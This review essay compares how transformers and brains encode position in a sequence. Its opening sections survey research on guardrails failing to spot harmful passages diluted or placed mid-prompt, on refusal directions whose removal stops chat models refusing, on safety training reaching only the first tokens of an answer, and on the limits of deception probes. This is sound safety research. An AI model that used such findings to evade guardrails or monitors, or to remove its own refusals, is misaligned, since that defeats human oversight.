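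The researchers filled other texts entirely with copies of the harmful passage to separate the effect of dilution from that of length. Detection fell from 85.4% to 67.5% in these texts, and from 76.0% to 25.1% in the Wikipedia texts. They conclude that dilution causes most of the drop and length causes some. However, filling a text with copies also puts the passage at every position, including the most favourable ones, and gives the guardrail many chances to detect it. The comparison therefore removes the effect of position along with that of dilution.

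To isolate position, the researchers ran a separate test in which they kept the length and the harmful passage fixed and placed the passage at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between. In prompts of 256 words, the guardrails' detection rate was 6.7 percentage points higher at the two ends than in between. At 16,384 words, the gap was 30.9 points. At a given length, dilution is the same wherever the passage appears, so the gap comes from position. Detection follows the same U-shape as the "lost in the middle" effect. When guardrails checked answers instead of prompts, the gap grew from 0.1 to 17.9 points, and detection was highest at the start at every length.

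Not every guardrail has this weakness. At 8,192 and 16,384 words, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard and PolyGuard performed well at every position, while NemotronReasoning-4B had a gap of 44 points. WildGuard and ShieldGemma detected almost nothing at any position. The pattern also changes at the longest length, where detection at the end of a prompt dropped from 55% to 31%. Filler on the same topic as the passage improved detection slightly, by 2 to 4 points.

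### Which heads read the harmful passage?

A guardrail produces its verdict at the last token of its input, so attention has to carry evidence of harm to that position. Chen and colleagues measured this attention in six guardrails. The share that went to the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 from the shortest texts to the longest, which were 128 times as long. The heads therefore still gave the passage disproportionate attention, but not enough to offset the added text. The logit for "unsafe" also fell relative to the logit for "safe".

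For each head, the researchers divided the attention per token on the passage by the attention per token on the filler, then looked for heads that ranked high on this ratio at every length. These heads were mostly between 40% and 70% of the way through the model. The 5% of heads that attended most to the passage accounted for 28% to 52% of all attention to it. Largely the same heads had this role in the models from which developers built the guardrails, and the safety training mostly strengthened them.

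Two interventions tested whether this attention matters. In texts of 8,192 words or more, hiding everything except the harmful passage raised detection from 47.8% to 70.2%, while leaving only an equal amount of filler visible lowered it to 24.0%. Multiplying the selected heads' attention to the passage by 8 raised detection by 6.4 points, and doing the same to random heads had almost no effect. The selected heads therefore contribute to detection, but even an eightfold boost produced less than a third of the gain from hiding the filler. Other heads, or changes in the hidden states, must account for the rest.

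The first repair splits the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, checks each one separately and labels the whole input unsafe if any piece is unsafe. The second sharpens the attention of the selected heads by dividing their scores by a number τ below 1 before the softmax. If the passage's tokens score 2 higher than the filler's, each normally gets 7.4 times as much weight as a filler token. With τ = 0.5, the difference becomes 4 and the ratio 54.6. Both repairs use settings that the researchers tuned in advance for each length, and neither requires retraining.

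Across five test datasets, splitting improved the average score by 21.8 points and sharpening by 12.6. Splitting needs more computation and adds little for guardrails that already perform well. It also raised the false alarm rate on harmless texts from 16.9% to 29.4% in the main test, because taking the maximum over more pieces gives more chances of a mistake.

Each piece is short and starts again at position 0, so splitting removes dilution, excessive length, unfamiliar positions and the disadvantage of being in the middle all at once. Its success therefore doesn't show which of these was the original cause.

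### Is there one refusal direction?

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states for 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and took the difference:

r = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

Removing this direction from the hidden states made the models stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a question about the benefits of yoga.

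The formula doesn't specify which token to use. In chat models, template tokens after the user's instruction mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the answer. Arditi and colleagues computed a separate r for each of these tokens in every layer. In Llama-3-8B, five tokens and 32 layers gave 160 candidates. They kept the one that best removed refusal, among those that could also cause refusal and barely changed the model's behaviour on harmless prompts.

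The best token differed between models. It was the last token of the prompt in nine models, the second-to-last in one, and the fifth-to-last in three, including both Llama-3 models. In those three, the fifth-to-last token marks the end of the user's turn. Later papers repeat this search or reuse its results. *COSMIC* (2025) also chooses among the last five tokens, and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the last token in Qwen3-8B but the fifth-to-last in Llama-3.1-8B. Two papers on "the refusal direction" may therefore have measured it at different positions in the prompt.

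Arditi and colleagues applied the chosen direction at every token. Their results show that one direction is enough to control refusal. They don't show whether the direction has the same meaning at every token, or at which tokens the intervention has its effect.

Evidence unrelated to token position also casts doubt on the idea that refusal has just one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. The directions differed, but steering a model with any of them had much the same effect. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that a family of directions can control refusal. So although a single direction can control refusal, the claim that refusal is a single direction looks too strong.

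### Harmfulness at one token, refusal at another

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared two prompt positions, the last token of the instruction and the last token of the template. A model usually refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones, so harm and refusal are hard to tell apart. The researchers therefore looked at harmful requests the model accepted and harmless ones it refused.

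The model's representations of accepted harmful requests were close to those of other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but close to those of other accepted requests at the end of the template. Similarly, refused harmless requests were close to other harmless requests at the first position and to other refused requests at the second. A probe at the first position would therefore mostly measure harmfulness, and one at the second would mostly measure whether the model is about to refuse.

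Zhao and colleagues also tested the two directions by steering. They followed a harmless instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", which they interpret as a sign that the model's judgment of harm had not changed.

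On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* pointed out that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by making the model more likely to produce words of refusal. If so, it could have favoured "No" regardless of the model's judgment of harm, which would make the test weaker evidence about that judgment. The result for the harmfulness direction doesn't have this problem.

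Reading the last token of an instruction has another drawback, because that token varies. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured a harm direction at the last instruction token in models from 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the values depended on which token ended the instruction. This can happen if more of the harmless instructions end with a full stop. In Arditi and colleagues' published samples, four of five harmful instructions have no final punctuation, compared with two of five harmless ones. The direction may therefore reflect punctuation as well as harm. After correction for the final token, prompt scores from pairs of models with the same training recipe still had an average correlation of 0.74, so some signal remained.

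The template tokens avoid this problem because they are identical in every prompt, but they have a different one. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, estimated how many dimensions the hidden states vary along at the template token where refusal is decided. The estimates were between 8.6 and 14.7 in four models, compared with more than 33 at ordinary words in three of those models.

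When directions are compared in so few dimensions, unrelated ones overlap a good deal by chance, which can make the comparison meaningless. In OLMo-3-7B, Reblitz-Richardson tested how far known moral directions overlap with a set of other moral directions. At the template token, the overlap was 0.40 to 0.47, below the 0.557 that random directions can reach. Because the test doesn't distinguish known moral directions from random ones at this token, it can't show that refusal is unrelated to morality.

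Reblitz-Richardson compared refusal with moral judgment using directions from the same token. Their cosine similarity was 0.10 in OLMo-3-7B, and chance alone could produce values up to 0.41. In 15 dimensions, roughly three in ten pairs of random directions are at least as close to a right angle, so chance would often produce the result that the paper calls active separation.

Zhao and colleagues took the harmfulness and refusal directions from different tokens, so a low similarity between the directions could partly reflect the difference between the tokens. Their results from the model's mistakes and from steering don't depend on that similarity, and they are good evidence that the choice of token changes what a probe measures.

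It is less clear that position itself is responsible, since the two places also contain different kinds of token. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) separates position from token type by taking the template tokens that normally open an answer and inserting them into the middle of one. Probes on the inserted tokens detected harmful content much more clearly than probes on the latest word of the answer. The signal moved with the template tokens, much as attention moved with the BOS token when Ruscio and colleagues placed it at position 8. *HARC* (2026) also found harmfulness and refusal directions within answers in five model families, and trains models to keep the two directions linked in both the prompt and the answer.

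### Safety training and the first tokens of an answer

Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that standard safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A model learns to begin with a refusal such as "I cannot", and an answer that begins this way usually continues as a refusal. The training does much less to make harmful text unlikely later in an answer. Qi and colleagues also showed that limiting how much further training changes the model's first tokens helps preserve its safety.

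An evaluation that looks only at the opening words tests the model where safety training is strongest. Arditi and colleagues used the probability of tokens that typically open a refusal as a quick measure when choosing their refusal direction, but judged the final results on complete answers. In one answer, the model said it could not help and then helped anyway, so they scored refusal and harmfulness separately.

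*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured the effect token by token, using 200 unsafe answers and three models. It compared standard preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, with a version that presents the examples in stages. Average suppression of unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with staged training. The weak effect on later tokens therefore depends on the training method and is not a fixed property of transformers.

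The new method seems to have strengthened suppression by about the same factor throughout the answer, without making it less concentrated at the start. Suppression grew 2.7-fold between positions 20 and 100 and roughly tripled over the whole answer. The paper describes this result as deeper alignment, which is right only in absolute terms.

This effect of position is real, but it comes from what the model has already written, not from the positional encoding. In training, the choice between refusing and complying nearly always comes at the start of the response.

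### Deception probes

For probes that detect deception, the choice of tokens seems to matter much less. These probes usually follow a method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. The model receives a true or false statement as its own answer, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to deceive, and the probe learns to distinguish the two cases. Their probe detected several kinds of deception well but sometimes flagged honest answers, partly because of how it combined individual token scores.

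Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, leave out the last five tokens of each answer. In "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", the early words don't reveal whether the statement is true, so a probe that reads only those words has to rely on the effect of the instruction. If it read the end, it could learn to recognize false statements instead. Token position determines what the probe learns here because it determines how much of the answer the model has already written.

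They then trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The five token choices were the first 5 tokens, the first 10, all but the last 5, all but the last 10, and the template tokens alone. The table shows how much of the variation in the probes' performance each factor explained.

| Factor | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be honest or deceptive | 70.6% | 71.0% |
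| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Facts used for training | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These are shares of variance, which exaggerate the contrast. The square root of 0.6/70.6 is 0.09, so in Gemma the choice of tokens typically changed performance about 9% as much as the instruction did, which is still small. But the comparison covered only which tokens to include, not whether to use a mean or a maximum, and that second choice made the difference in Gemini. It also provides no evidence about long inputs, where dilution would be worst.

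Most of the failures that Natarajan and colleagues studied occurred because the deception was unlike what the probes were trained to detect, not because of token position. On one set of lies told under pressure, the standard probe scored 0.374, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained with instructions about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. The researchers picked this probe after seeing the results, so 0.697 is optimistic, but reading other tokens would probably not have raised the score as much.

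Maps of individual token scores can help a researcher see what a probe responds to. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) prints one for the same answer under two system prompts, one describing an honest persona and the other a deceptive one, so any difference in colour reflects the context. It also maps the weights a learned-attention probe gives to the tokens of an answer that flatters the user. This second map can mislead because its colours show each weight relative to the spread of weights in that answer. Even if the weights were almost equal, making the probe close to a plain mean, the map would show some tokens as strongly preferred.

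## How do brains keep an item apart from its place in a sequence?

To repeat a phone number, a person has to remember both the digits and their order. Transformers also have to represent both items and their order. An item and its place occur together in any single sequence, so it is hard to study them separately in either brains or attention heads. Psychologists have studied how people remember sequences since the 1880s, largely by looking at the mistakes people make. Neuroscientists can now also record from thousands of cells while an animal holds a sequence in memory.

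### Chains, position codes and conjunctions

In 1885 Hermann Ebbinghaus proposed that each item in a list brings the next one to mind, an account called chaining. For the list A, B, C, D, memory stores the links A–B, B–C and C–D but doesn't represent position itself. An induction head does something similar when it uses one token to find the token that followed it. A rival account from 1911 links each item to a code for its place, so that "second" brings up B. With a conjunctive code, a neuron responds to an item only in one place, for example to B when it is second but not third.

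Brains could also encode order in how active each item is. If earlier items are more active, a person can recall a list by repeatedly choosing the most active item and then suppressing it. Hurlstone and Hitch, in *How is the serial order of a spatial sequence represented?*, found that the timing of people's errors fits such a gradient combined with position codes. A gradient alone can't store a list that repeats an item, because one level of activity can't represent two places. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* describes models that solve this with conjunctive cells, which respond to a particular item at a particular rank (ordinal position).

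### Evidence from mistakes

When people trying to recall A, B, C, D, E, F say "A, C", they more often go back to B than go on to D, as Osth and Hurlstone (2022) point out in *Do Item-Dependent Context Representations Underlie Serial Order in Cognition?* A chain would lead from C to D, whereas a gradient easily explains the return to B, because B is still more active than D.

Henson, Norris and colleagues (1996), in *Unchained memory*, tested chaining, the idea that people use each item as the cue for the next, with lists that alternated between easily confused items and distinct ones. If chaining is right, confusing one item should also impair recall of the item after it, but it did almost no harm. This result is less decisive than it once seemed, because Osth and Hurlstone reproduced the pattern by simulating a chain-like model. They assumed that the mix-up happens while a person is producing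 the answer, after memory has supplied the right item as the next cue.

Two other mistakes are harder to explain by chaining. When people hear a list in groups, an item that strays into the wrong group tends to keep its place, so the second item of one group turns up second in another. Items from an earlier list also tend to intrude in their original places. Chaining doesn't explain why the place stays the same, because the neighbouring items are different in each case. Osth and Hurlstone's simulations couldn't fully reproduce either effect. According to *A Retrieved Context Model of Serial Recall and Free Recall*, adding a shared item at the start of every list helps somewhat, but Logan and Cox still preferred a version of the model with position codes.

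These errors show that people store position, but they don't show how people count it. When every list has three items, the third item is always also the last. To separate the two, Henson (1999), in *Positional Information in Short-term Memory*, had 24 students read seven words with a pause after the third or the fourth. Henson could then test whether the last item in the group of three, when it was misplaced into the group of four, went to the third place or the last.

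Henson's theory gives each place in a group a code made from two markers, one strongest at the start and one strongest at the end. The table shows a made-up example in which each marker halves with every step away from where it is strongest.

| Place | Group of three (start, end) | Group of four (start, end) |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0.25) | (1, 0.125) |
| Second | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.25) |
| Third | (0.25, 1) | (0.25, 0.5) |
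| Fourth | | (0.125, 1) |

The code for the last of three items is much closer to the code for the last of four than to the code for the third of four, so the last items should swap with each other. Henson found this pattern, with swaps between last places making up 19% of the errors and swaps between third places making up 12%. Henson found the same preference in a second experiment, in intrusions from earlier lists. The effect is modest, though. In the main analysis it was reliable only when the shorter group came first, and grouping seemed to reduce swaps between third places more than it increased swaps between last places.

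Position codes may also depend on what is being remembered. Hurlstone (2019), in *Functional similarities and differences between the coding of positional information*, reports that grouping makes people more likely to swap items that hold the same place in different groups when they remember lists of words, but not when they remember sequences of locations. This matters because the best neural evidence comes from monkeys remembering locations.

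### A separate plane for each rank

Xie, Hu and colleagues published that evidence in 2022 in *Geometry of sequence working memory in macaque prefrontal cortex*. Two macaques watched two or three dots appear one after another, each at one of six locations on a ring. After a delay of 2.5 to 4 seconds, they had to look at the same locations in the same order. The researchers recorded 5,325 neurons in the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that is important for working memory, and analysed their activity during the last second of the delay.

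For each rank, they asked how the activity of the whole population changed with the location the monkey was remembering. Two dimensions captured most of the change, and in those two dimensions the six locations formed a ring, like the dots on the screen. The first, second and third items each had a ring in a different plane, and the planes were nearly at right angles to each other. The activity for the sequence a, b, c was approximately

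g₁U₁z(a) + g₂U₂z(b) + g₃U₃z(c)

where z gives a location's point on the ring, each matrix U places the ring in its own plane, and each number g sets its size. The formula's match with the data from one monkey was 0.95, 0.99 and 0.98 for the three ranks, where 1 is perfect. The separate planes preserve the order. If all three items shared one plane and had the same strength, the sum would be identical for "5, 2, 4" and "4, 2, 5".

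The planes also generalized to new cases. A decoder trained on some sequences could read the locations in sequences left out of its training, and one trained on two-item sequences worked on the first two items of longer ones. A decoder for the second item also worked when the monkey remembered only that item correctly, so memory for one rank can fail without the others failing. These results did not hold at every recording site, and the pattern for three-item sequences was weaker in the second monkey.

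The successful transfer to new sequences and lengths is better evidence for a reusable code than the right angles between the planes. With thousands of neurons, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so even unrelated planes will be nearly orthogonal. *A recurrent neural network model of prefrontal brain activity* even reports orthogonal memories in networks before any training, although the two items entered that model through separate inputs, which wasn't true of the monkeys' dots.

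Later studies examined how items get into these planes and move between them. In *Mental programming of spatial sequences in working memory*, Tian, Chen and colleagues had monkeys sort a remembered sequence forwards or backwards. Depending on the cue, items stayed in their planes or moved to others, and two temporary subspaces were active during the process. In *Oscillatory control over representational geometry of sequence working memory*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) linked the planes to theta waves, a slow rhythm in the brain's electrical activity. The timing of spikes relative to the wave depended on rank, and this relationship broke down when monkeys made mistakes.

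### Neurons that mix item and place

Individual neurons don't show the same separation. In one monkey, about 38% of neurons contributed to the first item's plane, 34% to the second's and 32% to the third's, with substantial overlap. Many neurons also changed their preferred location with rank. One responded most to location 6 when it came first, to locations 4 and 5 when they came second, and to locations 3 and 4 when they came third. Neuroscientists call this response to a combination of variables mixed selectivity.

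A made-up example with two neurons shows how a population can keep two items separate even when each neuron responds to both. Each item is either right (+1) or left (−1). Neuron A's firing rate, relative to baseline, is proportional to the first item plus the second, and neuron B's is proportional to the first minus the second.

| Sequence | A | B | A + B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
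| Right, left | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Left, right | 0 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Left, left | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Neuron B prefers right for the first item and left for the second, so no single label fits it. Yet A + B gives the first item exactly, A − B gives the second, and the two directions are at right angles. Whether item and place appear inseparably mixed or cleanly separate therefore depends on whether one labels the neurons individually or looks only at these two combinations.

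The code that Xie and colleagues call disentangled separates the ranks from each other, not position from content. Each plane represents a location at a particular rank, so the code as a whole is conjunctive. Song and Zhong's analysis of transformers did separate position from context. Finding orthogonality in both cases doesn't mean that monkeys and GPT-2 use the same kind of code.

### Position without the item in human replay

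*Human Replay Spontaneously Reorganizes Experience* (Liu, Dolan and colleagues, 2019) provides better evidence for a position code that doesn't depend on the item. The researchers studied replay, in which a resting brain rapidly reactivates a sequence it has learned. Participants first learned a rule for unscrambling pictures into two sequences of four. The next day, they saw eight new pictures in a scrambled order and had to apply the rule, while the researchers recorded their brains' magnetic fields with magnetoencephalography (MEG).

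During a later rest period, the brain signals for the pictures recurred about 40 milliseconds apart, in the order given by the rule rather than the order on the screen. In the second of two experiments, the scrambled order contained none of the correct neighbouring pairs, so participants couldn't have built the sequence by linking pictures they had seen together.

Liu and colleagues also trained separate classifiers to recognise a picture, its position in its sequence, and which of the two sequences it belonged to. The position classifier had to give the same answer for pictures in the same position in either sequence. It was right 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. During rest, the signals for position and sequence appeared about 50 milliseconds before the signal for the picture. The position signals also occurred in reverse order, from fourth to first, before participants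 had seen the new pictures, which a purely conjunctive code could not explain.

This evidence is more fragile than the monkey recordings. The position classifier was only a little better than chance, and the strength of replay didn't correlate with how well participants learned. *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state* (Kern, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) has since examined how hard it is to detect replay at rest with this type of analysis. The first experiment also has a simpler explanation. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* reproduced its reordered replay with a model in which a slowly drifting context links items shown close together in time. The correct pairs had shorter gaps between them in that experiment, but all the gaps were equal in the second.

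### Cells for places, times and progress

Researchers studying navigation found comparable codes much earlier. A place cell in the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, fires when an animal is in one spot, much as each of Claude 3.5 Haiku's character-count features covers one range of counts. Grid cells, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fire at many spots arranged in a regular lattice. Time cells fire at particular moments in an interval.

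In a new environment, place cells change where they fire, and those that fired in neighbouring spots largely stop doing so. Grid cells that fired in neighbouring spots still do. Grid cells are therefore more like a reusable position code, while many cells in the hippocampus are more like a conjunctive code.

A task can also have a structure separate from the space where it happens. El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, trained 13 mice to visit four locations in a fixed order for water and then start again from the first. Each new task used different locations but kept the same loop. After many tasks, mice often went straight from the fourth location back to the first on their first attempt in a new task.

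The researchers recorded from the medial frontal cortex of seven mice. About 74% of the neurons tracked how far the mouse had got towards its next reward, stretching or compressing their activity to fit the distance. Some neurons also responded to a particular stage of the loop, such as the second. When the same task was repeated, 78% of these kept their preferred stage, but in a new task only 24% did, where chance would be 25%. This suggests that they were not encoding ordinal position.

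Many of the neurons instead fired at a fixed lag after the mouse did something specific, such as reaching a reward at one location. A neuron that fires one stage after that event will seem to prefer the second stage if the location comes first, and the fourth if it comes third. When El-Gaby and colleagues aligned each neuron to its best reference event and tested it on a task they had held back, 39% matched, again with 25% expected by chance, so the explanation works for many neurons but far from all.

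They propose that the cells form a set of memory buffers, one for each possible step in the mouse's behaviour. Visiting a location starts a bump of activity in its buffer, which travels around a loop as the mouse progresses and returns to the start when it's time to visit that location again. Several bumps at different stages can store a sequence without a separate code for "second" or any new connection between a place and a rank. Supporting this, activity partway round a buffer predicted whether the mouse would later return to that step, even after the researchers accounted for its previous ten choices.

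### The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine

Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, connected research on navigation directly to transformers. They started from the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine (TEM), a 2020 model of the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex. TEM moves through an environment and predicts what it will observe next. If it observes a cat, then goes north, east, south and west, it should predict the cat again, even if it has never made the last move from that spot before.

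TEM keeps a vector g for its location and updates it with every action a:

gₜ₊₁ = σ(gₜWₐ)

Wₐ is a learned matrix for that action, and σ is a nonlinear function. Estimating location from one's own movements in this way is called path integration. To store an observation x, TEM multiplies every entry of x by every entry of g and keeps the products as one long vector p. This is a conjunctive code because each entry of p combines a piece of content with a piece of location.

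To recall what was at a location, TEM compares a query q with all its stored memories and adds them up, weighted by how well they match:

Σ_τ (q·p_τ) p_τ

The query contains the current location but leaves the content open, by filling it with ones. For example, take x = (1, 0) for "cat" and g = (0.6, 0.8). The memory p is then (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0). If the current location is (1, 0), the query is (1, 0, 1, 0), and its match with the memory is 0.6. That is also the dot product of the two locations. In general,

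q·p_τ = (sum of the entries of x_τ) × (gₜ·g_τ)

so the conjunctive memory can be searched by location alone. After TEM extracts the content from the memories, the result is

Σ_τ α(gₜ·g_τ) x_τ

if the scaling factors are the same for every memory. This is attention without the softmax, with locations as queries and keys and observations as values.

The algebra is exact only for a single retrieval step with the nonlinear function left out, whereas TEM normally includes that function and repeats the step. Whittington and colleagues also don't prove that α is constant, but argue that the model would probably learn to make it so, because otherwise it would favour some memories over others.

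The paper then tests the idea in simulation by training a transformer with a normal softmax on the same navigation tasks. Its queries and keys contained only position, its values contained only content, and it updated its position codes with TEM's formula instead of counting tokens. Some units in the position code developed lattice patterns like those of grid cells, and others developed stripes, which also occur in the brain. The softmax weights behaved somewhat like place cells, each active in a small area that changed at random in a new environment. The active areas of real place cells don't move entirely at random, because they tend to move to spots that fit the firing of particular grid cells. The paper suggests that other cells in the hippocampus could account for this.

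Whittington and colleagues' remaining claims are analogies that they don't test. They suggest that language areas of the cortex might work like a transformer and that grammar might be the equivalent of space. Their results also don't show that GPT-2 or a RoPE model works like a hippocampus. Of the four terms in the attention score used earlier for GPT-2, their model has only the position–position term, while an ordinary language model can also match content with content.

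### How do transformers compare?

The position codes differ most in where they come from. Sinusoidal encodings can also be written as a recurrence, since moving one token along rotates each pair of coordinates by a fixed angle. But the only action is "next token", and the designer chooses its matrix. TEM learns a different matrix for every action, so going north and then south brings it back to the same code. A standard positional encoding never returns to an earlier place in this way. DaRoPE is a little closer to TEM because it calculates some of its rotations from each token's hidden state. A transformer can also build its own codes, as Haiku does when it resets its character count at a newline.

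Binding an item to its position is easier for a transformer. The monkeys' prefrontal neurons had to hold three locations at once and keep the first apart from the third. A transformer has a separate vector for every token and can keep all of them available, so "dog" and its position go together because they are in the same vector. The closest equivalent to the monkeys' problem arises when one vector has to hold several items, for instance at the end of a list or in Kimi K3's running summaries. Searching for a separate plane for each rank would make most sense in those cases. Even then, language models can also find a paired item by its name or by a pointer, so they need not rely on position alone.

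Monkeys and transformers both often do better at the start of a sequence, but probably for different reasons. Xie and colleagues' monkeys remembered the first location best and showed no advantage for the last one. The rings were smaller for later items, and the planes for the second and third items overlapped more than those for the first and second, which could explain why the monkeys swapped later items more often. People recalling a list in order usually do better at both ends. Transformers also tend to favour both ends, but the causal mask and residual connections can produce this pattern before any training. Similar position effects are therefore poor evidence of a shared mechanism.

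A closer parallel is the blurred positional signal that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found, which is most precise for the first and last groups in a list. Henson's start and end markers would produce a similar pattern. His experiment could be adapted to test whether the model uses an end marker, by patching the pointer to the last group of a seven-group list into a nine-group list. If the model counts from the start, it should choose the seventh group, and if it uses an end marker, it should tend to choose the ninth.

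### Separating position from everything that changes with it

*Reading positional codes with fMRI* (Kalm and Norris, 2017) lists several things besides the item itself that brain researchers can mistake for a position code, because they change steadily through a sequence. Most of these have at least a rough counterpart in a transformer.

| What changes in a brain experiment | Counterpart in a transformer |
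|---|---|
| Number of items in memory | Number of earlier tokens |
| Passage of time | Token count |
| Weaker responses to later items | Shorter vectors from averaging over more tokens |
| Activity left over from earlier items | Information that attention copies from earlier tokens |
| Approach of a reward | Approach of the answer |
| Slow blood-flow signal in brain scans | None |

In one of their simulations, a brain area represents only the items, but each response includes some activity from the ones before it. If 60% of the activity carries over from each response to the next, the response to the third item is A + 0.6B + 0.36C, where A is the third item, B the second and C the first. Total activity grows from 1 to 1.6 to 1.96 over the three items, so a classifier can read an item's position from an area that has no position code.

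Subtracting the average response at each position removes a signal only if it affects the whole area equally. In real data from the visual cortex, some parts became more active during a sequence while others became less active, and a classifier could use the difference to identify position. Subtraction also doesn't remove another effect of leftover activity, which makes responses to nearby items more similar than responses to distant ones. Zuo and colleagues found the same pattern in untrained transformers. In both brains and transformers, similarity that fades with distance is weak evidence of a code for position.

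Good experimental design helps more than corrections afterwards. Xie and colleagues analysed activity after all the dots had appeared, when the number of items in memory and the time in the trial were the same for every rank. In a transformer, the equivalent is to examine a single token after the end of a list, so that the token's own position doesn't indicate which item is being decoded. Testing a decoder trained on two-item sequences on three-item sequences also helped to separate rank from time since presentation, because the second item is the most recent only in the two-item sequences. Researchers can test probes in the same way, using lists of different lengths.

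Liu and colleagues went further by measuring the position code on trials that showed the pictures in random order, which made an item's position independent of when it appeared. They also used trials in which participants judged which sequence a picture belonged to, so that the choice of button wouldn't reveal its position. A prompt can do something similar by stating the order, as in "Ann is third in the queue, Bob is first and Pete is second". A head that selects names by order of mention would then select a different name from one that selects by place in the queue.

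El-Gaby and colleagues' method of trying different reference points is also easy to copy. If a head seems to change its behaviour between prompts, its attention might depend on distance from a newline or a repeated name instead of from the start. Researchers could align the head's attention to each possible reference point and test the best fit on new prompts, much as El-Gaby and colleagues did with the mice.

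None of these controls shows that the brain uses the code. Kalm and Norris argue that a signal such as memory load could not guide recall, because a person would have to recreate the load to find the item that went with it. This is reasonable, but they had no direct way to test it. The main results from monkeys, people and mice also come from recordings, and the researchers did not change the position signal to see whether the remembered order changed. In a transformer, researchers can run this test by patching, as they did with the order of names in GPT-2 and the character count in Haiku.
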